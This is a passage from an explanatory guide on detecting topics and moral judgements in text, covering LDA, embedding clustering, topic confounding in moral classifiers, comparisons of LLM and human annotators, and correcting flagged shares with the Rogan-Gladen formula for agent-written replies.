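Keyword searches take little compute but miss questions like "Can my friend go first?" Mohile and Li (2026), in *From empathy to exclusion*, combined keyword searches with GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort tweets about immigration by the group they discussed: African, Asian, European, Latin American or Middle Eastern. The model scored 0.83 against human labels. They then compared the moral foundations in tweets about each group. Sorting errors can distort this kind of comparison. For example, if the model tends to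 put hostile tweets in the wrong group, the results can show a moral difference between groups that doesn't exist.

A list also covers only the topics its author thought of. The developer should regularly read a sample of the turns labelled "other" to find missing topics.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) finds topics without a list. It treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities:

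p(word | text) = Σₖ p(word | topic k) × p(topic k | text)

The algorithm receives only the word counts of each text and the number of topics to find. It adjusts both sets of probabilities until they fit the counts well. Words that often appear in the same texts, such as "boss" and "shift", get high probabilities in the same topic.

Suppose a post is 60% about work and 40% about family, and "cover" has a probability of 0.004 in the work topic and 0.001 in the family topic. Under the model, "cover" should make up 0.6 × 0.004 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0028 of the post's words. The work topic accounts for 0.0024 of that, so a given "cover" in this post has an 86% chance of belonging to the work topic.

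LDA returns lists of words, and a person has to name them. It ignores word order and needs a reasonable number of words per text, so it can infer almost nothing from a message like "What about Saturday?"

### Embedding, clustering and naming

Newer methods group texts by their sentence embeddings, so "GP" and "family doctor" can fall into one topic even if they never appear together. BERTopic, a widely used open-source program, normally works in four steps:

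1. An embedding model turns each text into a vector.
2. A second algorithm compresses the vectors to a few dimensions, which makes dense groups easier to find.
3. A clustering algorithm finds those groups and sets isolated texts aside as outliers.
4. The program describes each cluster by the words that are common in it and rare in the others.

Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its Claude models, adds an LLM before and after clustering. The LLM first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. Clio then embeds and clusters the summaries, and the LLM names the clusters and arranges them into broader groups. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out clusters with too few users.

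Both methods can mix topic with attitude. Embeddings reflect tone as well as subject, so angry messages about bills and about waiting times may form a single "complaints" cluster. The developer can reduce this problem in LLM summaries by asking for the subject without the user's opinion of it.

### Topics in a conversation

Conversations are harder to label than posts. After the agent refuses to move Dana up the list, the patient might write, "OK. And Saturday?" The detector needs the earlier turns to make sense of that question, but with too much context it may label it with the earlier topic, "waiting list". A reasonable compromise is to supply the last few turns and ask for the topics of the final turn only.

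One turn can also raise several topics, as in "The bill is wrong and I still don't have my prescription." A standard clustering method puts the whole turn in one cluster. The developer can split the turn into sentences first, or use a multi-label classifier.

A program can find changes of topic by embedding the few turns before each point in the conversation and the few turns after it, then comparing the two vectors. If their cosine similarity is usually about 0.7 and falls to 0.2 at one point, the topic has probably changed there. This works less well for gradual changes, such as a move from the amount of a bill to whether the clinic should charge for missed appointments.

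Topic and moral labels should cover the same stretch of text. If the developer labels topics by conversation and moral judgements by turn, the refusal about queue-jumping could count as a moral judgement about opening hours, because most of that conversation was about Saturday's hours.

### The topics of 100,000 moral dilemmas

In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues show how much human checking a good set of topics can take. They collected 108,307 posts from r/AmItheAsshole and ran LDA on the 102,998 written before 2020. They also tried other clustering methods and sentence embeddings, but found LDA the most suitable.

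Nguyen and colleagues first had to decide how many topic clusters to use. A common guide is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the words of texts it has not seen. By this measure, about 40 clusters was best, but several of these were too large and vague to be useful, each containing more than 15% of the posts. The team therefore used 70 clusters and corrected them by hand.

For each cluster, three of the researchers independently read the ten most probable words and a sample of six posts, then proposed a name. All three chose the same name for 17 clusters and similar names for 41. They agreed on names for nine more after discussion and could not name the other three. Many clusters shared a name, including five called "family", so merging them left 47 topics. These topics cover 93.5% of the posts.

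The researchers then asked 285 crowdworkers which topics described a post. Each post came with four suggested topics and "none of the above", and the researchers told the workers not to let their ethical judgement of the post's author affect their choice. In one version, the suggestions were LDA's four most probable topics. In another, random topics replaced the third and fourth.

| Share of answers that included | LDA's top four topics offered | Top two and two random topics offered |
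|---|---|---|
| First topic | 59.2% | 68.0% |
| Second topic | 50.4% | 58.4% |
| Third option | 39.3% | 8.2% (random) |
| Fourth option | 26.1% | 8.4% (random) |
| First or second topic | 81.9% | 88.4% |
| None of the above | 5.4% | 9.5% |

People rarely chose the random topics, so they were not just accepting whatever the survey offered. But they chose the same LDA topics more often when the alternatives were poor, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the other options. The survey also couldn't show which topics LDA had missed, except through "none of the above".

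The word-intrusion test is a check that takes less effort. People see a topic's top words mixed with one word from elsewhere, such as "dog, vet, leash, wedding, puppy", and try to spot the intruder. If they can't, the topic probably isn't coherent. Automatic coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur together, also correlate with human judgements.

### Pairs of topics

When shown LDA's top four topics for a post, people chose 1.75 topics on average, and LDA usually gave its first and second topics similar probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe each post by its top two topics.

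To find topics that attract each other, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log₂ [p(both topics) ÷ (p(first topic) × p(second topic))]

If 20% of posts involve family and 10% involve money, both would appear in 2% of posts by chance. If both actually appear in 4%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(0.04 ÷ 0.02) = 1. In the Reddit data, race and jokes appear together more often than they would by chance. So do restaurants and music, although neither seems to be a moral subject by itself.

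The moral significance of words varied with a post's pair of topics. Words related to independence were associated with less blame for the author in posts about communication and money, but with more blame in posts about time and work.

Topic also affected how well a moral dictionary worked. Every verdict is a judgement, but in 43% of threads the top-scoring verdict contained no word from the dictionary. This share was 28% for religion and over half for driving, phones and roommates. One of the missed verdicts criticised an employer for firing a grieving worker without first giving him a chance to improve, which Nguyen and colleagues read as an appeal to fairness and authority. A researcher who relied on the dictionary could conclude that people moralise more about religion than about driving, when the dictionary just has more religious words.

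The clinic couldn't reuse these 47 topics. None of them covers medical dilemmas, and the forum bans posts about violence and reproductive autonomy.

### When a moral detector learns the topic

Topic is a confounder when it is related to both the wording of a text and the chance that the text makes a moral judgement. Suppose a developer has 100 posts about policing, of which 60 make a moral judgement, and 100 about gardening, of which 10 do. A program that recognises only the topic flags every policing post and no gardening posts.

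| | Moral | Not moral | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing, all flagged | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Gardening, none flagged | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Both | 70 | 130 | 75% |

The program flags "The police station closes at six" as moral and misses "It was cruel to dig up her roses," even though its scores look like those of a mediocre but working detector. It is right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for always answering "not moral." Its F1 is 0.71 and its balanced accuracy is 0.77.

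A real detector would probably combine this shortcut with some genuine moral cues. During training, "police" helps it predict the label, so it learns to treat the word as evidence. The shortcut can improve accuracy as long as the two rates stay the same, but it fails when they change, for example when the developer applies the detector to an agent that answers routine questions for a police department.

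The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has differences this large. According to the counts in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022), 70% of its tweets about Black Lives Matter have a moral label, compared with 32% of those about the Baltimore protests. A classifier that knew only which of these two sets a tweet came from could label it "moral" or "non-moral" correctly 69% of the time. Individual moral labels are also spread unevenly across topics. About 60% of the corpus's degradation labels come from the MeToo tweets, so a detector could learn to associate degradation with any mention of sexual harassment.

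### Training on some topics and testing on others

Liscio and colleagues used the corpus to measure how well a detector transfers to a new topic. They treated each of its seven topics in turn as the target and the other six as the source, and trained BERT on different combinations of source and target data. The table shows average scores on the target topic. Micro-F1 gives more weight to common labels, including "non-moral".

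| Training data | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six other topics | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Target topic only | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Six other topics, then the target | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| All seven topics together | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| None (always answers "non-moral") | 0.46 | 0.06 |

When BERT was trained on six topics and tested on the seventh, it scored far better on average than always answering "non-moral", so some of what it learned about moral language carried over to new topics. But it did worse than that baseline on two topics. Its micro-F1 was 0.63 on the Baltimore tweets, where the baseline scored 0.65, and 0.84 on the hate-speech tweets, where the baseline scored 0.92. Moral labels are rarer in both sets than in most of the training topics, so the detector may have predicted moral content too often.

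Training only on other topics also made BERT's errors harder to defend. No annotator agreed with BERT in 40% of these errors, compared with 20% when it had trained on the target topic.

A small number of labels from the new topic helped a lot. BERT did about as well after training on the six other topics and 10% of the new topic's tweets as after training on 90% of the new topic's tweets alone. However, training on the new topic made it worse at the original six. With 90% of the new topic's tweets, its average macro-F1 on those six fell from 0.66 to 0.55, and it mostly missed moral content that it had previously found. A developer who adapts a detector to a new agent should therefore keep the old version for the old agent, or train on both sets of texts together.

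The problem persists with larger models. In 2026, Fu and Rizoiu described poor generalisation across domains as a main weakness of fine-tuned moral detectors.

### How moral wording differs between topics

In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) examined which words these detectors rely on. They trained seven BERT models, each specialised in one topic of the Twitter corpus. They used SHAP, which estimates a word's effect by comparing the model's predictions with and without the word, across many combinations of the other words in the tweet. They added up each word's effects over all the tweets in a topic and converted the totals into standard deviations above or below the average word.

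| Word and label | Impact in one topic | Impact in another |
|---|---|---|
| "Equality" for fairness | All Lives Matter: 21.9 | Black Lives Matter: 27.7 |
| "Treason" for betrayal | All Lives Matter: 2.6 | Black Lives Matter: 24.6 |
| "Brotherhood" for purity | All Lives Matter: 26.9 | Black Lives Matter: 8.3 |
| "Embarrassing" for degradation | Hurricane Sandy: −0.1 | Baltimore protests: 27.2 |

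"Equality" works in much the same way in both movements, while "embarrassing" signals degradation in tweets about the protests but is irrelevant in tweets about the hurricane. Some of these differences may come from word frequency, because summing effects gives higher totals to words that appear more often.

Liscio and colleagues also combined the differences into one distance between each pair of topics. Models scored lower on topics further from their own, with a correlation of −0.79. But every model had trained on the other six topics before specialising, so the scores partly reflect how much each model had forgotten and are weaker evidence about new topics than they seem. The relationship reversed for the Baltimore and hate-speech tweets, which have few moral labels.

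The word lists are still a useful check on what the detector has learned. If its strongest words for "harm" are "police" and "Baltimore", it has probably learned the topic. Words like "cruel" and "attack" are better evidence that it has learned something about harm.

### Keeping topic and morality apart

The simplest safeguard is to calculate scores within each topic. In the policing and gardening example, the topic-only program has a balanced accuracy of 0.77 overall but exactly 0.5 within each topic, the same as random guessing. This test needs enough moral texts in every topic. With ten moral gardening posts, one more miss lowers recall by ten percentage points.

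Holding out whole topics shows how a detector handles subjects it has never seen. The developer trains it on all topics but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each topic. Closely related topics should stay on the same side of the split. All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter had nearly the smallest distance between them of any pair of topics in the Twitter corpus, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other gets an easy test.

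Weighting the training texts can remove the shortcut itself. Huang, Wormley and Cohen (2022), in *Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting*, propose a method of this general type for moving detectors between social movements. In the simple example, the developer could give the moral and non-moral posts in each topic a total weight of 50:

| | Moral posts | Weight of each | Non-moral posts | Weight of each |
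|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 60 | 0.83 | 40 | 1.25 |
| Gardening | 10 | 5.00 | 90 | 0.56 |

With these weights, the topic no longer helps to predict the label. But ten gardening posts now count as much as 60 policing posts, which also magnifies the effect of any mistakes in the gardening labels.

Adversarial training, which MoralBERT used to hide the platform, can also hide the topic. But when topic and morality are related, it can push the detector away from correct labels. In the unweighted example, 86% of the moral posts are about policing, so even a perfect moral label reveals a lot about the topic, and the training penalises the detector for that. Weighting the posts first avoids this conflict.

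Hiding the topic has another drawback, because a detector sometimes needs it to interpret a word, such as "embarrassing". The detector should be able to use the topic to interpret a sentence without basing its judgment on the topic alone. Testing within topics is the most direct way to check this, and is worth doing even if the developer uses none of the other methods.

### The VALAWAI pipeline

In *VALAWAI*, Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues (2025) present a prototype that reports on public debate by combining moral labels with keywords, clustering and toxicity scores. According to VALAWAI's *Social media* page, the intended users are news professionals and monitoring authorities, who could use it to look for signs of polarisation, such as clusters with opposing moral values.

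The project's studies of the Italian debate on immigration show how the parts work together. Two example posts are "A ship with 60 refugees docked in Sicily this morning" and "Leaving 60 refugees at sea is a disgrace."

1. **Topic:** Brugnoli, Gravino and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Clustering of Social Media*, selected tweets with a short list of neutral terms, including the Italian for "migrant", "refugee" and "NGO". Both posts would pass. The search found 175,938 tweets from 516 accounts of news outlets, parties and politicians.
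2. **Moral label:** a BERT model assigns each tweet one of the five foundations or "no moral". The version in VALAWAI's *MFT Values Detection* also marks whether a tweet promotes a virtue or blames misbehaviour. Only the post about leaving refugees at sea should get a moral label, for care/harm with blame.
3. **Keywords:** extracted keywords can divide a broad topic into narrower ones, such as rescue ships and work permits.
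4. **Clustering:** the prototype groups similar texts. Brugnoli and colleagues instead grouped accounts, by how many people retweeted both.
5. **Toxicity:** a separate score estimates how hostile a text is. This helps to distinguish moral criticism from abuse, since a post can condemn a policy without insulting anyone.

When Brugnoli and colleagues used all the tweets, the accounts formed two large political groups and a minority of unaligned news sources. When they used only tweets with a moral label, the far left separated from the left, and the Five Star Movement from the right. The result is plausible, but there are fewer moral tweets, and having fewer retweets could by itself break a network into more groups. Repeating the analysis on a random sample of tweets as large as the moral set would test this.

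*Moral Values in Social Media for Disinformation and Hate Speech Analysis* (Brugnoli, Gravino and Prevedello, 2024) added a measure of toxicity to the same data and found that moral content was related to toxicity, engagement and the reliability of the source. These relationships may not hold for other topics. *Adversarial Behaviour in Moral Value Expression* (Prevedello, Verheyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the link between toxicity and moral values in the English Twitter corpus depends on the topic.

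### VALAWAI's two moral detectors

The project has tried two designs for the moral labels.

| | End-to-end model | Frame-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Method | BERT learns labels directly from annotated tweets | A parser finds events and roles, such as who harms whom, and links them to values |
| Topics | Immigration only | Not tied to one topic |
| Main strength | Accurate on its own topic | Few false alarms |
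| Main weakness | Unreliable on other topics | Misses many cases and covers few values |

The end-to-end model learned from 1,724 Italian tweets about immigration that Stranisci, De Leonardis and colleagues collected and annotated for *The Expression of Moral Values in the Twitter Debate*. Prevedello and colleagues call the model "very accurate" but give no score. Since all its training tweets concern immigration, it can't have learned to treat immigration itself as a sign of morality. It could still have learned to treat a narrower topic that way, for example if tweets about rescue ships are moral more often than tweets about permits.

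The frame-based model follows earlier research such as *Uncovering values* (Asprino, Bulla and colleagues, 2022), which used frames and knowledge graphs to detect moral content. Compared with human labels, it has low sensitivity and high specificity. For example, if 35% of tweets are moral, a detector that finds 20% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would be correct in about 92% of its flags, but would flag fewer than 8% of all tweets. An overseer could use the model to find clear examples to read, but would need to correct for missed cases before estimating how often an agent moralises.

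Prevedello and colleagues consider frames promising because replacing human labels with frame-based ones left the distribution of toxicity scores unchanged. This suggests that the model isn't biased towards the angriest tweets. But it could still miss most of the moral tweets, since a random tenth of them would have the same distribution.

A developer whose agent discusses many subjects could combine the two designs. The frame-based model can find clear moral judgements in topics the developer has no labels for. Annotators can then label a sample of turns from those topics, and the developer can train an end-to-end model on the new labels. The sample should include turns that the frame-based model did not flag, because otherwise the new model would learn to miss the same judgements.

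## Testing the detectors against human judgement

Two 2025 papers by Skórski and Landowska reached opposite conclusions about LLMs as moral detectors. In July, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* reported that LLMs missed much of the moral content that annotators had found and did worse than a fine-tuned encoder. In November, *Beyond Human Judgment* reported that LLMs typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators, with an average false negative rate of 19.4%, compared with 52.7% for people. Much of the contradiction comes from how each paper turned the annotators' labels into a standard.

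### LLMs against an encoder

*The Moral Gap* applied the any-annotator rule to the Twitter and Reddit corpora. It trained DeBERTa-v3-base, an encoder from 2021, on four fifths of each corpus and tested it on the rest. It also prompted five LLMs: Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini (both 2024), Claude Sonnet 3.7 (February 2025), o4-mini (April 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025). The table compares F1 scores for the encoder and Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two strongest LLMs in the test.

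| Foundation | Twitter: encoder | Twitter: Sonnet 4 | Reddit: encoder | Reddit: Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Claude Sonnet 4 missed 25% of the tweets labelled care, but 65% of those labelled sanctity and 68% of those labelled loyalty. GPT-4o-mini missed 88% of the loyalty tweets. A more detailed prompt that pushed the models to find more foundations mostly replaced misses with false positives. For sanctity on Twitter, it cut Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate from 65% to 42% but raised its false positive rate from 10% to 22%. The Reddit results for this prompt probably contain a copying error, because o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku have identical figures, to three decimals, in every category.

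### LLMs against annotators

*Beyond Human Judgment* added the news data and replaced the any-annotator rule with the Dawid-Skene model. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025). The table shows results averaged over the three models and three collections.

| Foundation | False negative rate: LLMs | False negative rate: people | False positive rate: LLMs | False positive rate: people |
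|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 10% | 51% | 20% | 9% |
| Fairness | 22% | 46% | 18% | 11% |
| Loyalty | 18% | 53% | 19% | 10% |
| Authority | 20% | 55% | 18% | 12% |
| Sanctity | 25% | 59% | 7% | 8% |

Overall, the LLMs wrongly flagged 16.1% of non-cases, while people wrongly flagged 10.1%. The paper calls this difference slight, but it is large in some cases. When detecting care in Twitter posts, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 36% of non-cases, while people wrongly flagged 7%.

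The top-quarter ranking also applies only to individual foundations. On the simpler question of whether a text has any moral content, the three LLMs ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles of Twitter annotators. On Reddit, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick ranked at the 14th percentile, but that corpus has only six annotators, so one place in the ranking makes a big difference. GPT-5 mini (August 2025), a newer model tested only on news, ranked near the middle of the annotators for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

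### What the aggregation rule explains

Claude Sonnet 4 appears in both papers, on the same two corpora. The table gives its false negative rate under each standard.

| Foundation | Twitter: any-annotator | Twitter: Dawid-Skene | Reddit: any-annotator | Reddit: Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 25% | 7% | 32% | 5% |
| Fairness | 32% | 9% | 49% | 12% |
| Loyalty | 68% | 20% | 54% | 9% |
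| Authority | 58% | 15% | 57% | 17% |
| Sanctity | 65% | 8% | 70% | 8% |

A simple calculation shows how much of this drop the aggregation rule alone could cause. Suppose a detector has the LLMs' average error rates, three annotators have people's average error rates, all four make mistakes independently, and 20% of texts truly express the foundation. The same detector output then gets three different results.

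| Standard | False negative rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 19% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Any of three annotators | 56% | 19% | 0.51 |
| Majority of three | 32% | 24% | 0.38 |

Under the any-annotator rule, more than half of the positive labels in this example are false alarms by annotators. The detector correctly leaves most of those texts unflagged, but the test counts each one as a miss. The rule alone can therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between the papers. This calculation assumes the error rates in *Beyond Human Judgment* are correct, so it shows that the two results are compatible but doesn't show that the second is right.

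### Differences that remain

The model's answers must also have changed between the two papers. The figures in *The Moral Gap* imply that Claude Sonnet 4 flagged about 16% of tweets for loyalty. In the later paper, it flagged 19% of the tweets without loyalty and a much larger share of those with it, so more than 19% overall. The same reasoning shows an increase for authority on Twitter and loyalty on Reddit. A different prompt is the most likely cause.

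The encoder also had an advantage over the LLMs because its training labels followed the same any-annotator rule as the test labels. It could learn from them how readily to flag a text, while the LLMs were given no examples. The choice of threshold may have helped the encoder too. For authority on Reddit, its false negative rate is 14% and its recall is 64%. At a single threshold these would add up to 100%, so they must come from different thresholds. If the researchers used the test labels to choose the threshold for F1, the encoder's F1 scores are too high. The LLMs answered only yes or no, so they had no threshold to adjust.

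*Beyond Human Judgment* gave the LLMs an advantage of their own by adding each one to the Dawid-Skene model as an extra annotator, so its labels helped set the standard it was tested against. For the reply about the brother's shifts, one "yes" and two "no" votes gave a 0.29 probability of fairness. Adding a "yes" from an LLM with the average error rates raises this to 0.67, and adding a "no" lowers it to 0.09, so with a threshold of 0.5 the LLM is counted as correct whichever label it gives.

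This problem is probably worst for the news data, which have only about 1.3 human labels per passage. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick all ranked at or above the 75th percentile on every foundation in these data. Estimating the standard from human labels alone before scoring the LLM would avoid the problem.

### An earlier test by majority vote

Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) had already compared LLMs with annotators on the Reddit corpus in *Large Language Models meet moral values*. They removed one annotator at a time, took the majority label of the others as the standard, and scored both the removed annotator and the LLMs against it. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4 (2023) with two prompts, the first asking whether a comment is moral and the second which foundations it expresses. The right-hand columns use only the texts labelled by the best annotator for each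 foundation.

| Foundation | Average annotator | GPT-4 | Best annotator | GPT-4, same texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Authority | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Purity | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

GPT-4 scored higher than the average annotator on every foundation, but well below the best annotator on loyalty, authority and purity. The gap for authority may be mostly chance, because the recall figures suggest that this comparison had only about four true cases. When deciding whether a comment was moral at all, GPT-4 had higher accuracy than the annotators but a lower F1 (0.81, against their average of 0.84).

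Skorski and Landowska criticise the study by Bulla and colleagues for using one corpus, dropping ambiguous comments and ranking annotators by a method that is not statistically robust. The objection about ambiguous comments is serious because an agent's replies will include many such cases. Bulla and colleagues left out French politics because annotators agreed too little about it. They also dropped comments that some annotators called non-moral and others linked to a foundation. Their final set has 5,594 of the nearly 18,000 comments, and the comparison with people uses only the half about everyday life.

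Bulla and colleagues required only half of the votes, so the further objection that they used strict majority voting is less accurate. When two annotators remained for a comment, one "yes" was enough, just as under the any-annotator rule.

### What "better than humans" can mean

A detector can outperform people at matching a standard that people define only when the standard comes from a group and the detector is compared with individuals. Bulla and colleagues interpret their result this way, suggesting that GPT-4 may be closer to the average judgement than a typical annotator is. Annotators get tired, skip things and have personal habits, and a vote cancels out some of these effects. Beating a single annotator therefore shows that a detector is consistent and close to the group's view, not that it understands morality better. If the detector shares a blind spot with the whole group, its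 score will be higher as a result.

Expert review can test whether the annotators as a group were wrong. The expert who checked disputed posts for *Beyond Human Judgment* mostly agreed with the LLMs. In one of the paper's examples, no annotator had marked a comment as moral even though it called someone's conduct "immoral and extremely disrespectful", which is clearly a human error.

However, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled that comment with all five foundations. Its explanation for sanctity was that the comment treats a therapist's confidentiality as sacred. It also applied the authority label to a comment urging the owner of a missing cat to call the police. These labels are debatable. The review covered only posts where LLMs had found more than people had, so it is good evidence that people overlook moral content, but weaker evidence that LLMs assign the right foundations.

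People and models can agree on every label for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and LLMs to judge 500 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark and choose the moral principles behind each judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and ChatGPT 5.2 (December 2025) matched the majority verdict in 88–89% of cases, about as often as people agreed with one another.

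Their reasons overlapped much less. For everyday scenarios, Machidon and colleagues divided the number of principles that two judges both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. The average was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and an LLM, and 0.69 between two of the three leading LLMs. The difference between 0.42 and 0.35 is modest, and people often disagree with each other about reasons. The 0.69 matters more for testing because it suggests that LLMs judge in similar ways, so a vote among three LLM judges would remove fewer errors than a vote among three people with the same individual accuracy.

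### An encoder on unfamiliar text

*The Moral Gap* also reports a result that weakens its case for encoders. When the researchers trained the encoder on one platform and tested it on the other, its average ROC-AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on Twitter and from 0.87 to 0.78 on Reddit. The table gives the average F1 over the five foundations, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 for comparison.

| Test texts | Encoder, same platform | Encoder, other platform | Sonnet 3.7, simple prompt | Sonnet 3.7, detailed prompt |
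|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Reddit | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The encoder's lead over the LLM almost disappears on an unfamiliar platform. This fits the CHARM results, where fine-tuning also helped mainly on familiar sources. An agent's replies probably resemble tweets even less than Reddit comments do, so a developer without labelled agent text has little reason to expect an off-the-shelf encoder to beat a prompted LLM.

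### Tests of newer models

The 2026 studies of newer models do not repeat the comparison with annotators on the three corpora. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, use no human labels. They asked eight LLMs to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short scenarios, then asked again after adding unrelated stories, irrelevant details or old chat histories. The number of features listed often changed, but their meaning stayed similar. This is encouraging for long conversations, where most of the text is irrelevant to any moral judgement. But the test measures stability rather than accuracy, so a detector that always overlooked sanctity would pass.

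Small changes to the answer format can still affect a model's moral judgements. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how much moral answers depend on the label attached to each option. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, both current in mid-2026, showed a clear effect when they answered without reasoning first. The effect shrank by almost 90% when they reasoned at length.

Models can also differ mainly in how readily they assign a label. *Lessons Without Borders* (2026) compared Schwartz labels from GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and attributed their disagreements more to different thresholds than to different rankings of the texts. A developer who switches to a newer model should therefore measure error rates again, even if the new model is more capable.

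### When moral texts are rare

The error rates from *Beyond Human Judgment* look acceptable until a developer applies them to ordinary conversation. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 replies and 5% of them express a particular foundation. With a false negative rate of 19.4% and a false positive rate of 16.1%, the results would be:

| | Detector flags the reply | Detector does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
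| Foundation present | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Foundation absent | 153 | 797 | 950 |
| Total | 193 | 807 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 193 flags (21%) are correct. If half of the replies expressed the foundation, 83% of the flags would be correct. When only 5% of replies express it, human annotators with average error rates would do no better than the detector, with about 24 of 120 flags correct. At that same 5%, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 4% for half of its flags to be correct.

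The problem is worse when a developer only wants to know whether a reply has any moral content, because a false alarm on any of the five foundations is enough to flag it. On Reddit, by the any-annotator standard, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 37% of the comments without moral content and missed 18% of those with it. At those rates, about one flag in ten would be correct.

### Recovering the true share

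The flagged share, 19.3%, is almost four times the true share. The correction used for the clinic's agent can undo this. It comes from an equation for the flagged share, where π is the true share, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate:

flagged share = π × (1 − FNR) + (1 − π) × FPR

Solving for π gives the correction, called Rogan-Gladen after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

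π = (flagged share − FPR) ÷ (1 − FPR − FNR)

Here, the corrected share is (0.193 − 0.161) ÷ (1 − 0.161 − 0.194) = 0.032 ÷ 0.645, or about 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw share is too high when the true share is below FPR ÷ (FPR + FNR), and too low when it is above. For this detector, that threshold is 45%, so the raw share will overstate how often almost any agent moralises.

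The correction depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated. Suppose people label 400 random replies, of which 20 express the foundation, and the detector labels a million. Using the 400 to estimate the error rates and then correcting the flagged share gives 5%, plus or minus about 5.6 percentage points. Counting only the people's labels gives 5%, plus or minus 2.1 points. Adding the detector's million labels this way makes the estimate less precise, because a small error in the estimated false positive rate applies to the 95% of replies that don't express the foundation.

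The PPI++ method avoids this by starting from the human count, then adjusting it if the detector flags a different share of the sample than of the whole collection. In this example, it would reduce the margin only to about 2.0 points. The detector is more useful when its false positive rate is low. At a rate of 1%, the Rogan-Gladen margin falls to about 1.6 points.

### When the correction fails

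The formula divides by 1 − FPR − FNR, which equals recall minus the false positive rate. If the detector is close to random guessing, this difference is close to zero, so dividing by it greatly magnifies small errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that recall must exceed the false positive rate. The formula can also give an impossible estimate, such as −6% if the detector flagged only 12% of replies. A negative estimate is a sign that chance or a wrong error rate has distorted the result, and rounding it up to zero would hide that.

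A more common failure comes from applying one set of error rates to different agents. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of true cases changes, provided the detector's error rates stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that these rates can differ between the models being judged. When Gemma 4 31B (2026) graded biology answers as correct or incorrect, its recall minus its false positive rate was 0.53 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) but 0.18 on answers by Gemma 3 12B (2025). In one comparison, using shared error rates made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The same mistake could lead a researcher to conclude that the less moralising of two agents moralises more.

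Correcting for missed problems can also fail when recall is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that found about a fifth of the problems in conversations with transaction agents. In one set, it flagged nothing. With no false positives, the correction divides zero by the recall and returns zero, however many problems the judge missed. The paper also warns against mixing units, such as using recall per type of problem to correct a count of individual turns.

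The labelled sample must represent the texts that the researcher wants to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends using the same sampling design to draw the labelled sample and the texts to be measured. Tweets chosen for their moral language don't represent agent conversations, so error rates measured on those tweets can't be assumed to apply to the conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its labelled examples centred on AI-written reviews, and it assumes that the error rates also apply to comparisons between human reviews, an assumption it calls plausible but untested.

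### A test protocol for agent-written text

The three corpora contain people's posts and news passages from 2016 to 2022, many of them selected for moral language. An agent's reply is often longer, more polite and more hedged. It may repeat the user's opinion before answering, or include a stock phrase such as "I want to be fair to everyone involved". A detector's results on these corpora can help a developer choose what to try first, but the developer needs new labels on the agent's replies to find out how well it works there.

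1. **Define the task.** Use one agent turn as the unit and show annotators the user's preceding message. The guide should explain how to label refusals, hedged advice and opinions that the agent repeats without endorsing.
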